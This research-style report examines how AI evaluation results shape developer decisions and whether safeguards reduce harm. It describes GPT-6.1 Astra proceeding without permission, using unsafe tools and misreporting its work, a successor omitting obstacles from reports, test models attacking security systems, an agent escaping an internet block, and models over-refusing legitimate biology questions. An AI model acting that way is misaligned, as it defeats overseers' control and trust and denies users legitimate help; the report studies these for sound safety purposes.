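- **The limits on cyber access: moderate, and close to strong.** An accident inside a test gives a company little reason to limit what its customers can do, whereas a Critical rating does, and OpenAI's framework had called for stronger safeguards in advance. The limits also had a cost. OpenAI warned users that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could include work unrelated to cybersecurity. The doubt is about how much of the restriction the result added, since OpenAI had tightened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February.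 A launch plan from before 6 August would answer that.

OpenAI also relied on test results when it decided to release Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September. In OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. However, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK institute had tested Astra before release without its standard safeguards and found that it attacked forbidden targets in simulations more often than earlier models did. A full register would list each of these results separately and record who at OpenAI had seen it before 3 September.

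### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled release

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in testing the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

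This case is easier to judge than the previous one because the model had a known release date, so there was a plan for the result to change. The cancellation was also awkward for OpenAI because it came a day before the company's annual developer conference. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, so it was not a general failure. According to the same article, OpenAI found it hard to make a model persistent without also making it overstep its limits. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain describing this as a trade-off.

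The cancellation has two other plausible explanations. The first is an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access. Within days, OpenAI had stopped all training and testing involving tools for its most capable models. The agent was running on a different model, so the incident gave no new information about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it may have made managers less willing to take a risk. The second is public pressure, since Altman had backed calls for slower development earlier that month. Either could have made OpenAI willing to cancel a release over less serious findings. But of the three explanations, only the test results explain why OpenAI cancelled this release while GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale.

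A change in the tests could also affect the comparison. On 22 September, OpenAI added results from updated versions of some alignment evaluations to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model (OpenAI, 2026, change log). If these included the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, the comparison would be fair only if both models had been tested on the same version.

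The evidence that the results were decisive is moderate. It would be strong if OpenAI had published the scores and the level that counts as failure. Without that level, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied the same standard to the next model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after holding back 6.1. OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as performing much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but being "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had rejected 6.1. The scores would show whether the fault was milder this time, whether OpenAI rejected 6.1 because it went beyond permitted limits, or whether the standard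 changed.

In April 2025 OpenAI overrode testers' doubts about GPT-4o's behaviour, then promised to let such doubts block a launch. Seventeen months later, poor results on behaviour blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Two launches are too few to attribute the difference to the promise, and much else changed in those months, including what a misbehaving model could do.

### Changes in what developers promise to do

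It is harder to judge a response against a commitment made in advance when the commitments keep changing. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety policies. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act, how binding the commitment was, or what had to happen after a result. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

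Readers often could not learn this from the developers' own descriptions of their revisions. For the eight revisions that came with such a description, Zhu calculated a silent revision rate:

strict rate = (changes not mentioned + changes mentioned only vaguely) ÷ all material changes

There were 392 material changes. Developers did not mention 118 of them and mentioned another 134 only vaguely, for instance by naming a group of commitments without saying whether they had been weakened or strengthened. The strict rate of undisclosed changes, which counts both groups, is 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned changes, is 30%. By the strict measure, developers did not disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. xAI published no description of any of its four revisions.

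The largest revision Zhu traced was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The policy sets out which evaluations Anthropic will run and what it will do about the results. Version 3.0 made 86 material changes to version 2.2, weakening, removing or relocating 56 commitments, strengthening 4 and adding 26. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening promises that bound it alone, but 58 of the 86 changes were still silent on the strict standard and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic never said that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published marked-up comparisons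 for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

Other developers' thresholds have also become vaguer. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous level of automated AI research as "substantially accelerating" progress, giving double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The later version keeps the phrase but not the number, so two people with the same test result could now disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. Zhu's figures rely on coding that no other person checked independently. Language models did check it, and they often disagreed with it about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. The strict rate also falls from 64% to 49% when sections of a policy are counted instead of single commitments. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is more robust, because it holds when any one developer is left out.

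A developer can improve its record in a register by promising less. Suppose that ten findings call for a pause under the policy in force and the developer pauses after four of them, keeping 40% of its promises. It then rewrites the policy to require a pause only for findings like those four. The next year it gets the same ten findings, behaves the same way, and keeps 100%. Researchers can avoid being misled by scoring each decision separately against the policy in force on the day of the test and against a fixed earlier version.

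New laws help only a little here. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed policy within 30 days and justify the change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include a changelog and send the AI Office a copy of the changed policy within five business days. Neither requires developers to list each changed commitment. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

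### Findings that nobody hears about

A company can make itself look good by reporting that it acted on a result, but it usually has no reason to mention a result it did not act on. The public record of responses is also very short. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model because of its cyber capabilities.

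A small amount of selection can make a poor record look excellent. Suppose that a developer has 100 serious findings and acts on 30. It publicises 20 of the 30, and only one of the other 70 becomes known. An outsider sees 21 findings, 20 of which led to action, and calculates a rate of 95% when the true rate is 30%. An outsider who can guess how much likelier a finding is to become public when the company acts on it can correct the odds:

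true odds of action = observed odds ÷ (chance of publication if acted on ÷ chance of publication if not)

In the example, the observed odds that a company acted on a finding are 20 to 1, but a finding is about 47 times more likely to become public if the company acted on it. Dividing 20 by 47 gives corrected odds of about 0.43, which means companies acted on about 30% of findings. Outsiders don't know how much more likely publication is when a company acts, but they can work out how large that ratio would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

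Selection can also bias the known cases in the opposite direction. The GPT-4o testers' doubts became public because the launch went wrong and OpenAI had to explain itself. If users had liked the update, hardly anyone would have heard that some testers were uneasy. Ignored warnings are therefore more likely to become public when they were right, while companies may not disclose hundreds of routine fixes because they are dull or because describing them would help attackers. So we can't use the known cases to estimate how often evaluation results change decisions, even if we trace each one carefully.

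Outside testers partly solve the problem when they publish their findings regardless of what the developer does, as the UK institute did with GPT-6 Astra. An auditor with access to the developer's internal log could do better by drawing findings at random and tracing whether each one changed a decision. If 15 of 50 findings had, the auditor would estimate that 30% of all logged findings change decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. This works only if the developer logs each finding before deciding how to respond and cannot delete the entry afterwards.

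## Checking whether the response reduces harm

Rerunning the test that prompted a repair is a poor way to find out whether the repair reduced harm. The engineers may have fixed only the model's responses to the prompts that failed. A developer that runs 20 noisy tests and reacts to the worst score will also usually get a better score on that test the second time, even if the repair did nothing. A more reliable check is to run both the old and new versions of the model on new prompts that the engineers haven't seen.

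### Testing a model with and without its safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results for two versions of each model. The pre-mitigation version tries to do whatever it is asked, so testing it shows what an attacker could get by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. Some developers train a model to refuse alongside other behavior, so they have to build this "helpful-only" version specially. The post-mitigation version is the one the public uses, and testing it shows how well the safeguards work.

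Refusal rates and tests of dangerous knowledge can each mislead without the other. A model may be safe to release even if it seldom refuses, as long as it has no dangerous knowledge. If it has a great deal of such knowledge but always refuses to share it, it may be safe behind a company's own interface, but not as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain until it stops refusing.

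As of March 2025, developers rarely reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model, while Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" Claude but didn't report how often it still refused. Meta said it ran some cybersecurity tests without guardrails, but the models still refused some requests. If the version meant to have no safeguards still refuses requests, the comparison understates the safeguards' effect.

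A comparison can also lead evaluators to credit the wrong safeguard. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested biology assistants in which a separate filter checked the answers of a model that already refused some questions by itself. Two of the six combinations of model and filter, both using Claude Opus, passed the main test, which required them to block risky questions more often than harmless ones without blocking too much legitimate work. Without any filter, Opus refused the risky questions 55 percentage points more often than the matched harmless ones. One filter narrowed that gap by 4 points and the other left it unchanged. If a company had added either filter after a failed evaluation and reported only the final refusal rate, it would have credited the filter with refusals the model was already making.

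Mahato also found that two Anthropic models refused about a third of legitimate biology questions before any filter was applied, while a Google model and an OpenAI model refused none. Safeguards don't always make a product worse for legitimate users. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compared a mental-health chatbot with its safety layer off and on, and in one comparison the layer roughly doubled the odds of a higher score for rapport. But a refusal rate can't be used to distinguish safeguards that make a product worse for users from those that don't. Mahato concludes that the biology results don't support any claim that biological risk was reduced. None of the automated graders in Mahato's study met its standard for judging what an edited answer still contained.

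### Why fewer bad replies may not mean less harm

Because users can try again, a repair can reduce their chance of getting a forbidden answer by less than it reduces the chance per attempt. Suppose a repair cuts the rate at which a model answers a forbidden question from 10% to 2%, a fall of 80%. If attempts are independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one answer before the repair and a 64% chance after it, a fall of only 36%.

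A change in the rate of harmful replies can also understate the reduction in risk. If a harmful project needs 20 correct answers in a row, lowering the model's reliability from 99% to 90% per answer cuts the chance of finishing from 82% to 12%. To convert a rate of harmful replies into a risk of harm, an analyst has to know how many replies the harm requires.

A bad reply may also have no effect on the person who reads it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind randomly assigned 10,101 people to three groups. One group read information cards that favoured a particular view. The other two talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to persuade them of such a view. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, with one of these groups. With the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

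In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies were manipulative when the model had instructions to manipulate and 8.8% when it did not, a reduction of 71%. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Both kinds of conversation influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures. In conversations on other subjects, the instructions led more people to strengthen their existing view about an investment and more people to switch their preferred health supplement. A count of manipulative replies would therefore have predicted some effects on people fairly well and others badly.

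### A trial with three groups

A randomised trial can separate the danger that a model adds from the danger that a safeguard removes. It needs one group with no AI, one with the AI but not the safeguard, and one with both. Call the share of each group that completes a harmful task H(none), H(off) and H(on). Then

danger added by the model = H(off) − H(none)

danger removed by the safeguard = H(off) − H(on)

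danger that remains = H(on) − H(none)

Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI, 30% succeed using the model without the safeguard, and 15% succeed using the model with it. The model adds 20 percentage points to the success rate, and the safeguard removes 15 of them, leaving 5. Without the no-AI group, nobody could tell that most of the people who succeeded despite the safeguard would have succeeded without the model.

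Few trials have had all three groups. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported any human uplift trial by July 2025. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used the internet, and the other also used Claude with its safeguards removed. Neither group used Claude with its safeguards on. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which surveys such studies, reports that an earlier Anthropic trial, from 2024, did include both a safety-trained and a helpful-only version of Claude 3.

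Gupta and colleagues tested an Amazon model before its release by having three groups of non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned without the model, one planned with it, and the third planned without it on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model gave a confirmed, material benefit only for radiological attacks.

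Amazon used the trial's findings to decide on mitigations, so it would have to repeat the trial with the mitigated model to learn whether they removed the radiological benefit. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the third group's improvement may have come from an extra day's work.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing another set of three groups: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. This design shows whether users contribute anything beyond passing on the model's answer. It doesn't test a safeguard, but their statistical advice still applies. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect above a limit fixed in advance. A developer would like to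 report "no significant difference" between people using its protected model and people using no AI, and a small enough trial will nearly always produce that result.

People in the no-AI group may use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that they may come across it in ordinary search results or consult a chatbot after hours. This makes the groups more alike, so the trial understates the danger the model adds.

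### What the largest laboratory trial measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial of 153 novices, the largest public trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, the participants, most of them undergraduates, worked without technical guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that biologists use to carry genes. All participants had the internet. The investigators gave 77 of them leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and blocked AI tools for the other 76.

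Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a rate ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). AI's effect could plausibly be anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The investigators had planned the trial around completion rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

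The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit at earlier stages. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the investigators tracked. In an analysis devised after the results were in, the investigators pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

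These figures all describe what access to AI adds. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which are filters that scan conversations for dangerous content, and no group used the same models with the classifiers on. The trial therefore estimates H(off) − H(none), though only approximately if the models' training still led them to refuse some requests.

The result does limit what a safeguard could have achieved in this setting, because a safeguard can't remove more danger than the model adds. If we treat the internet group's 6.6% completion rate as exact, the top of the confidence interval puts the AI group's rate at about 17%. Even a perfect safeguard would then have stopped only about 11 novices in 100. At the observed rates, it would have made no difference, because the AI group's completion rate was no higher than the internet group's.

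That limit does not hold for 2026 models. Participants in the trial did most of their work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case for frontier models, since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. Newer models have already given more help in at least one test. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports a virology trial in which people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Progress was uneven, since people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6.

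Anthropic also believes that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of part of the company's 2026 system card. This is the company's judgement, not a trial result, and it concerns actors very different from Hong's novices. If the company is right, a safeguard now has much more uplift to remove.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

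Laboratory trials control what people use but not why they use it, and few participants resemble the users a safeguard is meant for. Measurements in a live product cover real users but usually lack a control group. One example is the 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory replies that OpenAI announced in October 2025.

The figure refers mainly to an update of ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains. To assess the change, OpenAI estimated how often replies in live traffic broke its written rules, ran automated graders on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each subject, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies. The table gives the fall in the share of unsatisfactory replies. For the automated tests, this is calculated from OpenAI's published compliance rates.

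| Subject | Live traffic | Automated tests | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the other two methods compared it with an earlier GPT-5. Even so, the clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every row. They came from a network that OpenAI had assembled, and they agreed with one another on 71–77% of ratings, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

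The figures are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's response changed what ChatGPT wrote to distressed users. But OpenAI did not report whether those users later sought help, harmed themselves or switched to another chatbot. It also did not report a control group from the same weeks. The mix of users may have changed between August and October, and OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The figures therefore don't show that the new model alone caused the fall seen in live traffic.

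The relevant conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector that catches a useful share of them also raises false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the classifier it uses to block harmful content sometimes underestimates how serious a conversation is. If the tool that counts bad replies misses the same conversations, they are absent from the figures both before and after the update, and the measured reduction covers only the distress that OpenAI is good at recognising.

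### Releasing a safeguard to a random share of users first

Software companies often release an update to some users before others to catch faults early. If the company chooses the first users at random, the rest become a control group. Suppose a company gives a new self-harm safeguard to a random half of its users in the first week and to the rest in the ninth. For eight weeks, the two halves differ only by chance and in whether they have the safeguard. This design randomises the response but not the evaluation that led to it.

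The company should assign whole accounts, rather than single conversations, to each version, or the same person could get both. Before the safeguard starts, it should also decide which users count as at risk, for example from what they wrote in the previous month. If analysts instead compare only the conversations that a detector flags afterwards, users who dislike being referred to a helpline may learn to word their distress differently. Fewer of their conversations would then be flagged, and the analysts would be comparing two different kinds of user. For the same reason, analysts have to keep counting people who stop using the product. The model should not change during the trial, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises investigators to fix its version.

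Suppose 1% of at-risk users would need hospital treatment for self-harm during the trial, and the safeguard would reduce this to 0.8%. The company would need about 35,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small fraction of the 1.2 million users who OpenAI estimates show signs of suicidal intent each week. Learning what happened to the trial participants would be harder than finding enough of them, because an AI company doesn't see hospital records. It would need users' permission to link their accounts to health data, or it would have to rely on surveys, which people in serious trouble may not answer.

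**Ethical limits.** Investigators can't withhold a safeguard from suicidal people if they have good reason to think it works. A staged release is easier to defend if an independent board can stop the trial early and the company would have staged the release anyway, so that nobody waits longer because of the trial. Comparing two safeguards is easier still to defend when experts disagree about which is better. For example, both groups' chatbots might refer a user who talks about suicide to a helpline, but one would then end the conversation and the other would continue it. Everyone gets some protection, but the trial can't show how either safeguard compares with having none.

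Investigators can't cause harm with weapons or wait for it to happen, so their trials have to use safe stand-ins, such as the gene-carrying virus in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. Separate evidence must then show how results from the stand-in relate to the real danger. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that nobody can yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm from weapons built with AI's help.

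Trials that use safe tasks still need oversight. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends formal ethics review of such trials even where the law doesn't require it. The manipulation experiment had such a review. Its researchers used invented charities and supplements, and told participants the truth afterwards.

### Harm that moves to another model

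Hong and colleagues blocked every AI model except the ones they were studying. A three-group trial with the same restriction would measure what a safeguard achieves when users can't switch to another model. If the investigators let the safeguarded group use any other model on the market, they would measure the benefit that remains after displacement. Running both versions would show how much displacement reduces the benefit.

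Displacement also grows with time, because open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. Their safeguards offer little protection against a determined user, since, as Bowen and colleagues note, people can remove them with further training. Restricting one closed model can therefore delay such a user only until an equally capable open-weight model appears. The time this takes is the open-weight lag, and it gives an upper bound:

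harm averted ≤ monthly harm prevented if nobody could switch × lag in months × (1 − share of harm that moves at once)

Suppose a restriction would prevent ten serious cyberattacks a month if attackers had no alternative, but attackers immediately carry out four of the ten with other products. The restriction then averts at most 18 attacks if the lag is three months, 36 if it is six months, and 72 if it is twelve. An analyst who ignored displacement would claim that it averted 120 attacks in the first year.

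The lag between closed and open-weight models has to be measured on the dangerous capability, because an open-weight model may match a closed one on general benchmarks and still be months behind at hacking or virology, or the reverse. If a rival company releases an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards before an open-weight model catches up, the lag has to be measured to that release date instead. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so some users will have to wait longer than the measured lag.

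The bound can be too low when defenders use the delay. For example, OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. If software makers repair their products before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model, the attackers will find fewer flaws to exploit, and the limits will have permanently prevented some harm.

The bound also doesn't apply to people who aren't looking for a way around the safeguard. If a chatbot refers a distressed teenager to a helpline, he is unlikely to download and retrain another model, but he might open a different app. A staged release could help measure this if the investigators asked users in both groups which other chatbots they had turned to.

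## Choosing a measure when the harm is rare

A trial of a chatbot safeguard can count hospital admissions for self-harm, which is common enough among at-risk users to show up in groups of 35,000. Harms such as AI-assisted pandemics are too rare to count this way, so researchers have to measure something more common and work out how it relates to the harm.

### When there are too few events to count

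A clean record sets only a loose limit on the risk. Suppose that n independent trials each have the same small chance p of causing harm. The chance that all of them pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a rate above 3/n would probably have produced at least one event by now. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

95% upper bound on the rate, after no events in n trials ≈ 3 ÷ n

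A deployment-year is one AI model in public use for one year. After 300 deployment-years without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 deployment-years. With 50 models in use, that rate would mean a catastrophe every two years on average.

Showing that a regime has lowered the rate takes far more data. Suppose that a regime halves the rate of harm, and researchers follow two groups of models with equal exposure, one under the regime and one outside it. They expect *a* events outside the regime and *a*/2 under it. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a standard error of about √(1/a + 2/a), or √(3/a). For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true logarithm has to lie 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so

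0.693 = 2.80 × √(3/a), which gives a = 3 × (2.80 ÷ 0.693)² ≈ 49

The study therefore needs about 49 events without the regime and 24 with it. For other effect sizes, the number of events needed without the regime is 7.85 × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)², where r is the rate with the regime divided by the rate without it.

| Fall in the rate of harm | Events without the regime | Events with the regime | Deployment-years per group, if the rate without the regime is one per 100 |
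|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 49 | 24 | 4,900 |
| 20% | 355 | 284 | 35,500 |

With 50 models in use, it would take almost two centuries to detect a halving of the rate. These figures also assume that events are independent. If one flaw causes ten accidents in a week, researchers learn little more from the ten than they would from one.

### What a clean test result proves

Testers can run thousands of prompts in an afternoon, but the same arithmetic limits what they learn. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculates how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 or, if a safety improvement has worked, to one in 2,000. Testers try 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and see no harmful answer. The likelihood ratio,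 which compares how probable this result is under the two rates, is

[(1 − 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77

A likelihood ratio of 1 would be no evidence for either rate. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one about a 44% chance. By the rule of three, the 520 clean prompts show only that the rate is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174.

Finding no harmful answers is much stronger evidence of a low rate when harmful answers are more common. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on the same 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. Even one harmful answer would be mildly reassuring, because we would expect about five at the higher rate.

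The number of prompts needed to be confident that a model is safe rises steeply as harmful answers become rarer. Kaur calculates this number for a regulator who thinks the two rates equally likely and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

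The calculation treats prompts as independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

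The prompts also have to resemble what people will ask. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Better attacks help more than longer lists of prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence if unsafe models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and safe models on one in 2,000. But a campaign that also breaks 85% of safe models is far less informative, and readers cannot tell the two kinds of campaign apart if developers publish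 only a success rate. A campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because the attackers choose each prompt based on the last answer.

### Conditions for a good proxy

However many prompts testers use, they are counting harmful answers, which are a proxy for harm. Medical researchers have worked out conditions under which a proxy can replace the outcome it stands for. The best-known come from the statistician Ross Prentice. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogate endpoints, explains, he required that a valid test for an effect on the proxy also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, breaks this into four conditions. In plain words:

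1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the proxy.
3. The proxy and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Among people with the same value of the proxy, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The last condition requires the proxy to capture the treatment's whole effect. Suppose a study of a chatbot law uses the rate of harmful replies as its proxy for self-harm. If the law also leads parents to take their children off a risky app, self-harm may fall while the app's rate of harmful replies stays the same, and the proxy would miss that benefit. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

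The criteria have a more basic problem when harm is rare. Researchers need to observe enough true outcomes to show that a treatment improves them, and with that many they would have little need for a proxy. They can check a proxy for catastrophes only against more common harms, such as fraud or self-harm, and then have to assume that the relationship also holds for catastrophes.

### The heart drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

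Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors hoped that drugs to suppress these beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* calls a landmark, tested this idea. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the investigators enrolled 1,498 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour, and assigned 755 to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo.

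The drugs reduced minor irregularities in heart rhythm, but the investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because too many treated patients were dying. Their risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm was 3.6 times that of the placebo group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9), and their risk of death from any cause was 2.5 times as high (1.6 to 4.5).

Extra beats were a sign of danger, but the drugs affected survival in ways that the number of beats didn't capture. A researcher who measured only the beats in CAST would have recommended drugs that killed people. The problem was milder in the ovarian screening trial, where the proxy improved without a clear change in deaths. An AI safeguard could also improve its proxy while harming people if it reduced harmful replies by ending conversations that help suicidal users, as Miers and Yeh fear.

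CAST is not an isolated case. According to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), many drugs that the US regulator approves early based on a proxy never reach full approval after trials that measure the real outcome. These cases don't show that proxies always fail. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the CAST result to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. A proxy for AI harm likewise needs separate evidence for each kind of harm and each kind of response.

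### Checking a proxy against past changes

Schultzberg proves that a proxy can meet Prentice's conditions in every trial and still be useless for predicting the result of the next one. This is because the proxy's relationship with the outcome may vary from one change to another. For example, one repair might remove harmful replies that people would have acted on, while another removes just as many that they would have ignored. To rely on a proxy, researchers need to have measured both it and the outcome for a set of past changes. They can then check whether the changes that improved the proxy more also improved the outcome more.

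Schultzberg tried this on 183 headline changes that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correction for measurement error, changes in the rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. To keep the risk of adopting a useless or harmful headline to at most 10%, a team would have needed the rating to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it would have had to test every headline on readers. This shows that a team can measure a proxy precisely and still learn almost nothing about the outcome. It isn't evidence against safety tests, because clarity and clicks are different goals.

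The method needs a record of many past changes. In simulations, the decision rule was meant to limit the share of adopted changes that do no good to 5%. Rules derived from 100 past changes broke this limit 20% of the time, and rules derived from 400 broke it 6% of the time. A large software company may have run that many experiments, but nobody has measured the effect on harm of 100 evaluation regimes. Individual repairs to chatbots are a more realistic kind of change to record, if developers follow what happens to users after each one.

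### Ranking the available proxies

Without such a record, the best guide is how many steps separate a proxy from the harm. The table starts with the most distant.

| Proxy | What it leaves out | How it can improve while harm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Whether real users ask for, receive and use dangerous answers | Developers train the model on similar prompts |
| Time to repair a flaw | Whether anyone exploited the flaw | Developers repair trivial flaws quickly, or start the clock late |
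| Misuse and misbehaviour rates in real traffic | Whether a bad reply hurt anyone | Users switch products, or phrase requests so that a detector misses them |
| Near misses | How close each one came to causing harm | Staff stop reporting them |

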